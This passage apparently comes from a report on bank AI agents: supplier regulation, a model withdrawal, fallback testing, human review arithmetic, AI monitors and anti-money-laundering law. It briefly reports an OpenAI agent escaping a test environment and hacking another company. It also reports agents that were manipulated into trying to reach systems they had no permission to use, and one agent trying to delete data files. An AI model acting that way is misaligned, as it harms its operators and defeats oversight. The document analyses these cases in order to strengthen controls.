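They designated 19 companies in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The Law Society Gazette's *Telecoms and cloud giants on DORA list* also mentions Bloomberg, Orange and Deutsche Telekom. According to a contribution published by Eurofi (2026), a European finance forum, the oversight has been fully operational since January 2026, and subcontracting is one of the next subjects it will address. The British Treasury designated its first four suppliers in July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists them as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle.

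Neither list includes a specialist AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Some of the designated cloud companies belong to groups that develop their own models, and they also host other developers' models. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) suggests that European authorities may look more closely at undesignated companies by assessing how designated ones manage subcontractors. That scrutiny could extend to a developer whose model a bank buys through a cloud host, but not to one that runs its own servers and sells to the bank directly.

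Both lists may grow. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. At a conference in Paris on December 2, regulators signalled that DORA's oversight could eventually extend to specialist AI companies (PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026)). In the meantime, European banks pass the requirements on to their suppliers through contracts. After the three authorities issued a statement on advanced AI in July, Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) told suppliers to expect more scrutiny of their security and subcontracting.

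Designation would give supervisors information that no single bank can demand, such as how a developer tests an update before thousands of customers receive it. It would do less to help them keep a service running. As a last resort under DORA, national authorities can make banks stop using a supplier, but if the supplier is hard to replace, this would cause the disruption the law aims to prevent. Risk managers also doubt how far European regulators can impose their will on foreign technology companies, according to WatersTechnology's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*. They gained another reason for doubt in June 2026, when an order from the American government cut off two leading models.

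### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic, an American AI developer, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for cyber defence. On June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from distributing either model to any foreign national, including those living in the United States (Fortune, 2026). The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

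Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a script that messaged Fable 5 about once a minute. The script got its last answer just before 9:58 p.m. and an error at 9:59 p.m. Willison had quoted Anthropic's statement at 9:01 p.m., so customers had about an hour's public warning, or slightly more.

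The error message told users to switch to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not affect. In Anthropic's own products, new sessions moved to another model automatically. Software that called Fable 5 directly received errors until its owner changed the settings, 9to5Mac reported. An agent would normally call the model directly and so receive these errors.

For a bank in Sydney, the cut-off came at 11:59 a.m. on Saturday. If the alert agent had depended on Fable 5 and staff had not noticed until 9 a.m. on Monday, about 37,500 alerts would have arrived in those 45 hours. A good monitoring system would have notified someone on Saturday, but that person would still have needed the authority to choose another model and a reason to trust it.

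There appears to be no public evidence that the withdrawal stopped any bank's agent or interrupted a banking service. This is only weak evidence that banks could cope with losing a model. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, too short a time for a careful bank to test it and put it in charge of payments. Anthropic's other models kept working, and a bank that suffered a brief failure would have had little reason to publicise it.

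British banks did complain about Mythos, but because they could not get it. Two weeks before the order, they still lacked access to the model, which they wanted for finding weaknesses in their own systems, according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (2026). In July, only a very small number of banks in Britain had it, mostly the local operations of American lenders, according to Seers' *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. The complaining banks lacked a tool they wanted, whereas the alert agent would lose one it already relied on. The withdrawal did affect supervisors. *UK financial regulators’ tone shifts on AI after frontier models access shock* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the Bank of England and the FCA sharpened their warnings after it.

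Ordinary due diligence would probably have missed the risk. A bank checks whether a supplier is solvent, secure and able to deliver, and Anthropic could have passed all three checks. CPS 230 asks banks to consider risks from a provider's location, which a bank could read to include an order from the provider's government, but before June few would have planned for an order that took effect the same evening.

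### Why a replacement needs testing

A programmer might switch the alert agent to Opus 4.8 in five minutes, but checking whether it still works would take far longer, because the bank wrote and adjusted the agent's instructions to suit how the old model behaved. The new model might apply "ask for an invoice if the supplier is new" more strictly and needlessly ask established customers for invoices. It might also call a tool in the wrong format or refuse requests that the old model accepted.

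A new model can be as accurate as the old one but make different mistakes. Suppose each gets 200 of the day's 20,000 alerts wrong, but only 50 of those alerts are the same. The new model then makes 150 mistakes a day that the old one did not. The bank may have put its extra checks, such as a rule for payments to newly registered companies, where the old model was weak. Those checks could miss most of the new mistakes.

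The bank would therefore have to repeat the tests that supported the old version, including the one on roughly 30,000 alerts needed to show that wrongful releases are rare. If it ran the new model in a simulation for a week and then on a small share of real alerts for 16 days, testing would take 23 days. Fable 5 was gone for less than three weeks, so a bank that started testing a substitute on the night of the withdrawal would still have been testing when Fable 5 returned.

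The same arithmetic shows how much notice a contract should require before the developer retires a model. Thirty days would be enough for one successful round of tests. If the first round exposed a problem that took a week to fix, and the bank then repeated both tests, it would need 53 days.

A safer approach is to test a substitute before the bank needs it. The bank could send 5% of alerts, or 1,000 a day, through a second model at all times and compare the two models' error rates. It would then have recent evidence that the second model works and staff who know its weaknesses. This takes considerable work, since the bank has to test two sets of updates and maintain two sets of instructions. It would hardly be worth the effort for an agent that only drafts internal summaries.

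A bank may also need to test the original model when it returns. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks certain cybersecurity requests and sends them to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The alert agent would seldom trigger it by reading invoices, but an agent that repairs a bank's software might have part of its work done by a different model. A bank that bought the model through a cloud host may also have waited longer for access, because Anthropic restored its own platform on July 1 but promised access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft only "as quickly as possible".

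If the bank buys its agent from a vendor, the vendor might switch models without telling the bank. Payments would continue, and the bank might learn months later that an untested model had released some of them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to record when they suspended access to a model and which substitute they used, and to check whether their vendors could still be sending requests to the suspended model. A bank would want to log the model version with every payment so that it could later find all the payments a particular version had released.

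### Many banks on the same few models

A larger worry is that many banks could lose the same model, or get the same faulty update, on the same day. Suppose 20 banks use agents, and each model has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a year. If every bank used a different model and the faults were independent, the chance of at least ten banks being hit in the same year would be about 1 in 88 million. If all 20 used one model, the chance would be 5%, and the fault would hit all of them at once. In both cases each bank's own risk is 5% and the average is one affected bank a year, so a bank looking only at its own risk would see no difference.

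If one bank stops its alert agent and holds every unreviewed payment, the harm falls mostly on its own customers, but if 20 banks do so at once, wages and suppliers' bills go unpaid across the country. DFSA similarly notes that actions which protect one institution can amplify disruption when many take them together. The banks might also all switch to the same substitute and overload it. Criminals could gain as well, because a hidden instruction that fools the alert agent at one bank might work at the other 19.

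The danger is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because banks that share a model do not have identical agents. One bank might limit releases to $1,000 and another might require staff approval for new payees, so the same bad update could cost the first bank little and the second almost nothing. Sharing a model also has benefits. If one bank finds and reports a fault, the developer can fix it for all of them.

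One reply is to spread banks across more suppliers. If the 20 banks were divided equally among four models with independent faults, at least ten would be hit only if two or more models failed in the same year. The chance of that is

1 − 0.95⁴ − 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4%, down from 5%. On the other hand, the chance that at least one group of five is hit rises to about 19%. For the financial system, more frequent but smaller failures are probably a good exchange.

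The suppliers have to be independent, however, and in June they were not. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic found in tests that several other models, including OpenAI's older GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws that had led to the order against Fable 5, so the government's concern could have extended to them. Two American developers may also use the same cloud host. The DFSA warns that a varied set of direct suppliers can conceal reliance on the same models, infrastructure and identity services. For example, a bank might buy its alert agent from one vendor and its lending agent from another without knowing that both use the same model.

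Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Starling Bank and an adviser to the British government, urged the UK in July to build relationships with AI companies outside the United States, such as in China and France. Doing so would reduce exposure to a single government's orders, but a Chinese supplier would bring its own political risks.

Open-weight models offer more protection against withdrawal. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the model, so a bank can run its own copy. The developer cannot switch off or update that copy without the bank's consent. The bank can keep using the version it tested for as long as it likes, unless a government forbids it.

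In exchange, the bank takes on work that a supplier would otherwise do. It needs computers powerful enough to run the model, or a cloud host, which brings back one of the shared dependencies. It must also fix security problems itself, with no developer under contract to help. If many banks choose the same open-weight model, they still share its weaknesses. A fraudster can also download the model and test thousands of altered invoices on it before sending one to a bank.

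Open-weight models and extra suppliers therefore protect a bank better against losing a model than against shared errors. Controls that do not depend on any language model, such as a fixed limit on payments released to one payee, do more to protect against shared errors. Supervisors also need to know which banks share a model. APRA collects a register of material service providers from each bank every year, and European authorities collect registers of technology contracts. If those registers also recorded the model and version behind each critical agent, a supervisor could find out within minutes of a model's withdrawal how many banks to call.

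## Human oversight and the person held accountable

The bank has to decide which of the agent's decisions an employee will check and who will be accountable for the rest, regardless of who supplies the model. The reviewer and the accountable person are usually different people. A reviewer may approve a payment without having any say in how the agent works, while the executive accountable to banking supervisors for the payments business may never see an alert.

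### Approving, watching and answering

Human-in-the-loop means that a person approves an output or action before it takes effect. For example, the alert agent recommends releasing the building firm's $6,000, and the money waits until an employee agrees. Human-on-the-loop means that a person watches a system as it acts and can step in. The agent would then release the money itself while an employee follows its decisions on a screen. The difference matters most when the employee does nothing, because the payment waits under the first arrangement but goes through under the second.

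One agent can work under both arrangements. The alert agent passes payments above $10,000 to an employee, so a person is in the loop for those. For smaller payments, a person is on the loop only while someone is watching the screen. Even an attentive watcher has limited power, because the agent works faster than she can read and released money is seldom recovered. She will more often prevent later wrongful releases than stop the one she is reviewing.

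Accountability is a duty to explain why the bank used the agent as it did, and to bear the consequences if the explanation is poor. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the FSB in July 2026, treats accountability as separate from oversight. According to the bank, accountability means that an identifiable person owns the system, its approved use, its controls and the material decisions made through it. Oversight is the set of mechanisms for monitoring, challenging and stopping the system. A bank can have one without the other. For example, it might have many reviewers but no executive who decided whether they had enough time.

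If a bank leaves accountability vague, blame tends to fall on the person closest to the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A reviewer who approves 160 alerts in a shift risks being blamed in this way.

### The FSB's draft and final practices

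In June 2026 the FSB published twelve draft sound practices for comment. Four concerned how an organisation governs AI as a whole, and the other eight concerned individual uses, from assessing risk and choosing a model to managing suppliers.

The tenth practice was human oversight, which the FSB considered meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A bank weakens that incentive if it pays reviewers by the number of alerts they clear, because they can earn more by approving everything. The FSB suggested rewarding the quality of reviewers' decisions and investigating cases where they consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, which it called rubber-stamping.

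The draft also described other forms of oversight. Under "human-in-command", people decide how much autonomy a system gets and set its limits. The FSB intended this approach for highly autonomous systems such as agents. "Contestability" lets a customer appeal to a person. Under "AI-in-the-loop", AI helps to monitor other AI and alerts people, who decide what to do. The FSB thought this might become necessary as firms use more AI. It also thought that monitoring of agents might sometimes have to be continuous or "performed by AI", although firms and individuals would remain accountable. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that some members of IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems.

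The FSB's suggestions for agents that move money included requiring human approval above a certain value, recording every transaction, and restricting agents' direct access to payment systems so that a person carries out the transaction. The alert agent's $10,000 limit fits the first suggestion, but the agent releases smaller payments directly, so a bank that adopted the third suggestion would have to redesign the agent.

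About 120 organisations and individuals responded, according to a list from the FSB (2026). Banks mostly liked the range of options, and the American Bankers Association's *ABA Comment Letter to the Financial Stability Board* (2026) calls the section on oversight "in general very well done". Their main worry was that supervisors would read the section as requiring a person to check everything. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a global association of financial firms, wanted the practice renamed "human accountability and effective oversight". The IIF's *Response to Consultation* warns that firms might otherwise assign people to checks of little value. It also reports that 81% of the firms the IIF surveyed in the first half of 2026 used AI to automate or support the governance of AI models.

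That figure covers any kind of AI support, so it does not mean that 81% of firms let AI oversee agents. The respondents would also save money if supervisors expected fewer manual reviews. But the GFMA (2026), which represents firms in financial markets, made a good proposal to judge oversight by whether it works in practice rather than whether a review step formally exists. A bank that replaced its reviewers with software would also have to meet that standard.

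The FSB published the final text on October 15. It still contains twelve voluntary practices, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The biggest changes concern agents. The Express Tribune reports that the FSB now calls for the risk-based approval triggers and for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses. Policymakers had become more worried about AI systems getting around safeguards, partly because an OpenAI agent had escaped a test environment in July and hacked another company. The FSB's own case studies also gave reason for caution. At a large life insurer, testers manipulated agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

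The triggers build on the draft's mention of human approval for high-risk actions. JPMorgan Chase's response suggests choosing them according to an action's consequences, whether the bank can reverse it, how sensitive it is and whom it affects outside the bank. For the alert agent, triggers could include any release to a supplier registered in the past month and any addition to the list of trusted payees. The payment system should enforce both, because if the bank relies on the agent to ask for help when unsure, a forged invoice that convinces the agent will never reach an employee.

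### Agents as "synthetic employees"

In the June draft, the FSB also suggested that as firms use more agents, they adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The idea is attractive because banks already know how to limit the damage an employee can do. They give a new clerk an identity, a job description, a spending limit and a manager. They check the clerk's early work more closely and raise the limit as they come to trust the clerk. An agent that handles alerts needs most of these things, and a payments manager would understand all of them without having read about model validation.

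The comparison fails when the bank relies on qualities that people have and agents may lack. Suppose a manager tells a clerk to clear the queue by five o'clock. The clerk knows without being told that releasing every payment would be disastrous, and she fears losing her job. An agent with the same goal might release too many payments, and the threat of dismissal does not deter it. Managers also infer competence from related work. A clerk who can make sense of a complicated trade invoice will almost certainly notice a wrong date on a simple one, but an agent may manage the first task and fail the second.

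An agent also differs from a clerk in that the bank runs many copies of it. A clerk who misunderstands the fraud policy gets some of her 48 alerts a day wrong, and her colleagues may correct her. If the agent misunderstands it, every copy makes the same mistake on all 20,000 alerts. An agent's character is also less stable than a person's. A vendor's update may in effect replace the agent with a new one that keeps the old one's access, track record and spending limit.

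Comparing an agent to an employee can also lead a bank to test the agent too little. A bank can run an agent through 30,000 practice alerts before deploying it, or have it repeat yesterday's cases with one detail changed. It could not reasonably ask a clerk to do either. A bank that assessed agents the way it appraises staff would miss the better evidence these tests can provide.

Industry groups objected to the phrase for other reasons. UK Finance (2026), the British banks' trade body, wanted the FSB to present it as an illustration rather than an expected approach. GFMA and JPMorgan Chase preferred a description of the controls themselves, such as being able to trace each action to an agent and to whoever authorised it. The FSB removed the suggestion from the final text. The Express Tribune reports that the text instead says firms should recognise that agents "do not reason like humans"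 and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This is an improvement, because a bank can still give an agent an identity, a spending limit and a manager without assuming that it has a clerk's common sense. It also avoids implying that an agent could share the blame as an employee could.

### How many reviewers the alert agent needs

Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes to check one of the alert agent's decisions. That is less than the ten minutes an employee would spend on an alert from the beginning, because the agent has already gathered the evidence. Reviewing every alert would take

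20,000 × 3 = 60,000 minutes, or 1,000 hours, a day.

Reviewing 20,000 alerts at three minutes each takes 1,000 hours, or 125 people working eight-hour shifts. If people review only the 5% that the agent escalates, they have 1,000 alerts to check, which takes 50 hours and needs about seven people.

Now suppose that 1% of the agent's decisions are wrong, or 200 a day. The escalated alerts include 60% of these errors, and the reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see. The number they correct is

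200 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 96,

which leaves 104. More than half of the errors get through, even though the bank can truthfully say that a person reviews every alert the agent finds difficult.

Of the 104 errors, the reviewers missed 24 and never saw the other 80, so even perfect reviewers would leave 80 errors a day. If the bank instead chose better triggers, so that the 1,000 alerts sent to reviewers included 90% of the errors, the same seven people would catch 144 and leave 56. Improving the choice of alerts can catch more errors than improving the reviewers, but a bank will struggle to do it without checking a random sample of the alerts that nobody escalated, because it has no other way of knowing that the 80 errors exist.

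Reviewing everything, with the same 80% catch rate, would leave 40 errors. The extra 118 people would remove 64 errors a day. If each person costs the bank $400 a day, removing an error costs about $740. That looks like good value for wrongful releases of several thousand dollars but not for short delays to legitimate payments, so the bank might review all releases and few holds.

Reviewers also introduce errors. The agent decided 880 of the 1,000 escalated alerts correctly, and if reviewers wrongly reverse 5% of those, they add 44 errors and raise the day's total from 104 to 148. Reviewers make more of these errors under time pressure. Seven people can review 1,120 alerts in a day at three minutes each, so if a wave of scams doubles escalations to 2,000, they must either leave 880 customers waiting or cut each review to about 100 seconds.

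### Experiments on automation bias

The 80% catch rate is the most doubtful number in this calculation because people tend to rely too much on automated systems, a habit called automation bias. They may follow a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested both errors with students who monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments showed that it was wrong.

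Experience helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but less than a bank might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced group classified about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 46%.

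If reviewers of payment alerts did as badly as the radiologists, the seven people would catch between 24 and 55 of the 120 errors they saw, and between 145 and 176 errors a day would remain. The comparison is imperfect because a payment reviewer can telephone the customer, whereas the radiologists had only the images and the suggestion. Still, the bank should measure its own reviewers before it assumes they catch 80% of the errors they see.

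Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a task like screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also stopped searching sooner when tools were rare.

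This weakens the case for reviewing everything. Errors occur in 12% of escalated alerts but only 1% of all alerts. If the miss rates from the experiment carried over, seven reviewers would miss about 19 of the 120 errors they saw and leave 99 in total, while 125 reviewers would leave 60. The extra 118 people would then remove 39 errors, at a cost of more than $1,200 per error, instead of the 64 expected if both teams caught 80% of the errors they saw. These figures are only illustrative, since reading an invoice differs from scanning an image, but a bank that assumed an 80% catch rate for both teams would probably overestimate how many errors the larger team would catch.

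*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do better than people alone when the people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This suggests that the bank should escalate alerts that its employees can judge better than the agent can, for example because a call to the customer would settle the matter. These may not be the alerts the agent is least certain about, since an unclear invoice may be just as unclear to an employee.

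A bank could also hide the agent's decision until the reviewer has recorded her own. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made 199 participants think before accepting an AI system's suggestion, for instance by deciding for themselves first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. If deciding first doubled the time per alert to six minutes, the bank would need 13 reviewers instead of seven.

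The bank can measure the catch rate by planting alerts on which it knows the agent's decision is wrong, as airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into luggage scans. Fifty planted alerts a day would take two and a half hours to review. If the catch rate is around 80%, five days of planted alerts would measure it to within about five percentage points. The results would also give the bank evidence for GFMA's test that a policy requiring human review cannot provide.

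### When AI does the monitoring

An AI monitor can check all 20,000 decisions without the lapses that boredom causes in human reviewers. Suppose it catches 70% of the agent's errors. If the two systems fail independently, the monitor reduces 200 errors a day to 60. But if half of the errors come from a weakness that both systems share, such as misreading a certain kind of forged invoice, the monitor catches none of those and 70% of the rest, so 130 remain. MSP Advisory raised this problem in its response to the FSB and argued that automated challengers must fail independently of the systems they oversee.

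A bank can make the agent and its monitor less likely to fail in the same way by using a different model for the monitor and giving it information the agent did not see. If the agent relied on the invoice, the monitor could ignore it and look at where the money went next. The bank can then plant errors to test whether the monitor has different weaknesses from the agent.

People still have to respond to the monitor, so they are subject to automation bias again. The students in the flight experiment missed events because their automated aid did not alert them, and employees watching a dashboard could easily do the same. The bank therefore needs people to check some decisions without waiting for an alert, even if only a few dozen a day.

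### Naming an executive in advance

As agents take on more work, the people responsible for them make fewer individual decisions. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* summarises a British review of AI in retail finance, which describes a spectrum of autonomy that runs from people performing and directing tasks to people setting boundaries, granting permissions and observing outcomes. If an agent at the far end makes faulty payments, the responsible executive will not have approved any of them, so any judgment of her conduct has to rest on the boundaries she set and how she used the information she received.

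Australia and the UK both have laws that can support such a judgment. Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, which APRA and ASIC jointly administer, has applied to banks since March 2024. Banks must register their directors and most senior executives as "accountable persons", who are together responsible for areas such as operations, technology and risk management. Each must act with honesty, integrity and due skill, care and diligence, and deal openly with the regulators. They must also take reasonable steps to prevent matters that would harm the bank's prudential standing or cause it to materially breach certain financial laws.

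Under the Australian law, reasonable steps include appropriate governance and risk management, safeguards against inappropriate delegation, and procedures for finding and fixing problems. Giving an agent the power to release money is delegation in the ordinary sense of the word, though Parliament presumably had delegation to other people in mind. Executives who hold the same responsibility are jointly accountable, so the heads of payments and technology could not avoid accountability by blaming each other. If an accountable person fails in these duties, the bank must cut that person's variable pay, and the regulators can disqualify the person from such roles. The law sets no fine for the individual's failure.

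The UK's Senior Managers regime, which has covered banks since 2016, lets regulators fine individual managers. The PRA or FCA must approve senior managers before they start, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. To act against a manager, a regulator must prove that the bank broke a rule in an area the manager was responsible for, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach.

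American supervisors can fine and ban individual bankers too, but the United States has no equivalent system for assigning responsibilities to named executives in advance. So after an AI agent fails at an American bank, supervisors may first have to work out who was in charge of it.

A British case that predates AI agents shows how a regulator applies the reasonable-steps test to technology. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' data to a new platform, and many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its main technology supplier adequately. The supplier had assured TSB that it was ready, and the PRA found that Abarca had not done enough to make sure the bank examined those assurances. An executive who accepts a vendor's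 test results for an agent without asking what the tests covered would be in a similar position.

### An agent that passed every test

Suppose a bank's head of payments deploys the alert agent after it passes every test the risk committee approved. Months later, a gang finds a way to forge invoices that the agent accepts. Over ten days, the agent wrongly releases 400 payments of $6,000 each, a loss of $2.4 million.

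The loss alone does not put her in breach of either regime. A British regulator would first have to show that the bank broke a rule, for example by having inadequate controls. In Australia, $2.4 million would hardly affect a large bank's prudential standing, so unless the bank had also materially breached a law, the regulators would have to rely on the general duty of skill, care and diligence. In both countries, the passed tests would be good evidence in her favor, but how much they helped would depend on the other facts.

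| What else happened | Did she take reasonable steps? |
|---|---|
| Nobody had seen this kind of forgery before. Daily checks found it on the tenth day, and she stopped all releases within the hour | Probably |
| The vendor had updated the model since the tests, and nobody had repeated them | Probably not, because a different version had passed |
| The risk team had asked for tests with forged invoices, and she had refused because they would delay the launch | Almost certainly not |
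| Reports showed that reviewers approved 99.9% of escalated alerts in 20 seconds each, and she did not ask why | Doubtful, because she had a warning that oversight was failing |

An approved test limits what a manager can reasonably blame herself for only if it was sensible when the bank chose it and the agent and the frauds it faced had not changed much since. The FCA has said that it judges managers by what a competent person in the same role would have done at the time, which should protect her from being judged in hindsight over the choice of test. That standard should not require her to understand how a language model works internally, since hardly anyone does. She can still ask what the tests left out, what has changed since, and how many errors the bank expects to miss.

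An executive who is unsure where regulators would draw the line and fears for her career may have a person approve every payment. A signature on each one looks like a reasonable step, even if the reviewers have no time to read what they sign. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the FCA to explain by the end of the year what level of assurance it expects from senior managers whose firms use AI. A useful answer would give managers credit for measuring how well oversight works, not just for having it. The head of payments could defend her choice if she knew that seven reviewers would leave about 104 errors a day and had compared the cost of those errors with the cost of more staff. Her choice would be much harder to defend if she had only been told that a person reviewed every difficult case.

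## Agents that do a bank's anti-money-laundering work

When a bank suspects that a customer's money comes from crime, it must report the suspicion to the authorities, often within days and without telling the customer. An agent helping with this work can make the bank break the law by missing something suspicious, or by finding it and releasing the payment anyway. The duty depends on suspicion, a state of mind, and the legislators who imposed it were thinking of people.

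### From payment to report

The work starts with monitoring software, which scans transactions for patterns that criminals use and raises an alert when it finds one. An investigator gathers evidence about the customer and either closes the alert or concludes that the activity is suspicious, in which case a compliance officer reports it to the country's financial intelligence unit. The unit passes useful reports to the police. FinCEN does this job in the United States, AUSTRAC in Australia and the National Crime Agency in the UK.

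Say the building firm, now a customer of an Australian bank, deposits A$9,500 in cash one Monday, A$9,800 the next day, and similar amounts twelve more times that month. Australian banks must report every cash transaction of A$10,000 or more within ten business days, so the firm may be splitting its deposits to avoid those reports, a practice known as structuring. Or it may simply have customers who pay in cash. An investigator would compare the deposits with the firm's invoices, wages and past behavior.

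A fixed script can handle reports on large cash transactions, because they need no judgment. Investigation suits an agent better, since it means searching many records and choosing each search based on what the last one found. An agent can also draft the resulting report. It is hard to measure how well agents do this work, because successful laundering seldom produces a complaint.

Karataev (2026) argues in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks* that success now depends less on getting information quickly than on recognizing when not to trust a machine's output. If the agent describes the building firm as "a seasonal cash business" and leaves out that the firm has no employees, an investigator who reads only the summary will probably close the alert.

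Investigating laundering also differs from investigating fraud because the customer is the suspect, not the victim. When the alert agent asks the building firm for an invoice, it may tip off a criminal. In September 2026, American regulators issued a joint statement on what banks may tell customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a bank may ask about a payment's purpose or the source of the money, but may not reveal that a suspicious activity report exists. A customer could ask the agent whether the bank has reported him, and a language model might answer truthfully. The safest control is to keep these reports out of any system that the customer-facing agent can read.

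### Whose suspicion is it?

The four main laws define the duty in similar words but set different deadlines.

| Law | What the bank must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US Bank Secrecy Act rules | Transactions of $5,000 or more that it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect involve crime | 30 days after it first detects the facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect |
| Australia's anti-money-laundering act | Matters it suspects, on reasonable grounds, are relevant to a crime | Three business days after forming the suspicion, or 24 hours for terrorist financing |
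| UK Proceeds of Crime Act | Laundering that it knows of, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect | As soon as practicable |
| EU Regulation 2024/1624, from July 2027 | Funds or activities of any value that it knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect are linked to crime | "Promptly" |

In 2006, the English Court of Appeal held that a person suspects something if he thinks there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that it is true. A language model probably does not think anything in this sense. The duty falls on the bank, which has no mind, so courts usually attribute to it what certain employees know and suspect. None of the four laws clearly extends that treatment to software.

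For most purposes this gap matters less than it seems, because the American, British and EU wording also requires a bank to report if it had good reason to suspect, even if nobody did. If the agent's file lists fourteen deposits just below A$10,000 and no invoices to explain them, the bank has good reason to suspect, whether a person or an agent collected the evidence.

The Australian wording requires an actual suspicion as well as reasonable grounds for it. A bank whose agent wrongly closed the alert could therefore argue that it never suspected anything. This would not help it much, because Australian banks have a separate duty to monitor their customers, and letting software close alerts badly may breach that duty.

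Using agents may also widen what counts as reasonable grounds. Under the European Union's regulation, a bank must assess transactions against any relevant fact it knows or possesses. A bank could once argue that an investigator had no time to search six databases for a deposit of A$9,500, but that argument is weaker if an agent can search all six in a minute.

British law relies partly on individual employees' fear of punishment to get suspected laundering reported. A bank employee who has reasonable grounds to suspect laundering and fails to report it can go to prison for up to five years, but only if they received the information through work. If the agent reads the building firm's file and closes the alert, no employee has received the information, so the threat of prison no longer encourages anyone to report the case. The bank itself still faces legal risk, especially if its controls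 were poor.

### When the deadline starts

Suppose the agent writes "pattern consistent with structuring" on Monday, and an employee reads the note on Thursday and agrees. The Australian report is due that Thursday if the agent's note counts as the bank's suspicion, or the following Tuesday if the bank formed its suspicion only when the employee agreed.

American examiners have long accepted that the 30 days for filing a suspicious activity report do not start the moment monitoring software flags a transaction, because the bank needs time to review it. This makes sense when the software only flags transactions, but an agent may have already finished the review, so its note is closer to an investigator's conclusion. The safest policy is to start the 30 days when the agent recommends a report. Otherwise, a bank could leave thousands of recommendations in a queue and still claim that it had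 suspected nothing.

The laws also differ on records. Under the EU regulation, a bank must record each assessment of suspicion, including the information it considered and the result, even if it decides not to report. It must keep the record for five years after the relationship with the customer ends. In October 2025, FinCEN told American banks that they need not document a decision not to report.

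At 20,000 alerts a day, the alert agent could produce 7.3 million such records a year. Writing them costs almost nothing, but a record is useful only if it shows what the agent relied on. A model's written reasons are not reliable evidence of that, so the bank should also save the documents the agent retrieved, its searches and their results, and the model version. Another investigator could then form an independent view of the case.

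### What the EU regulation leaves to people

Regulation 2024/1624 will apply directly to banks in every member state from July 10, 2027. It allows banks to make decisions with automated processes and AI systems, on three conditions.

One is that a person must meaningfully intervene in decisions about whether to start, refuse or maintain a relationship with a customer, carry out an occasional transaction (one for somebody who is not an established customer), or increase or reduce the checks on a customer. Releasing a payment for an established customer is not on that list, so the alert agent could still release the building firm's $6,000 by itself, but it could not close the firm's account without a person. Asking the firm for one invoice probably counts as ordinary monitoring, but asking for documents with every payment would arguably increase the checks.

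The customer must also be able to get an explanation of a decision and challenge it, except where the decision concerns a report of suspicion.

The remaining condition limits the system to data that the bank obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence. That chapter covers transaction monitoring, so payment histories qualify. A request for information from a financial intelligence unit comes under a different chapter. Read literally, the regulation would prevent the agent from using such a request in its decision, even though the bank must consider every relevant fact it holds. A person would have to consider the request together with the due diligence data.

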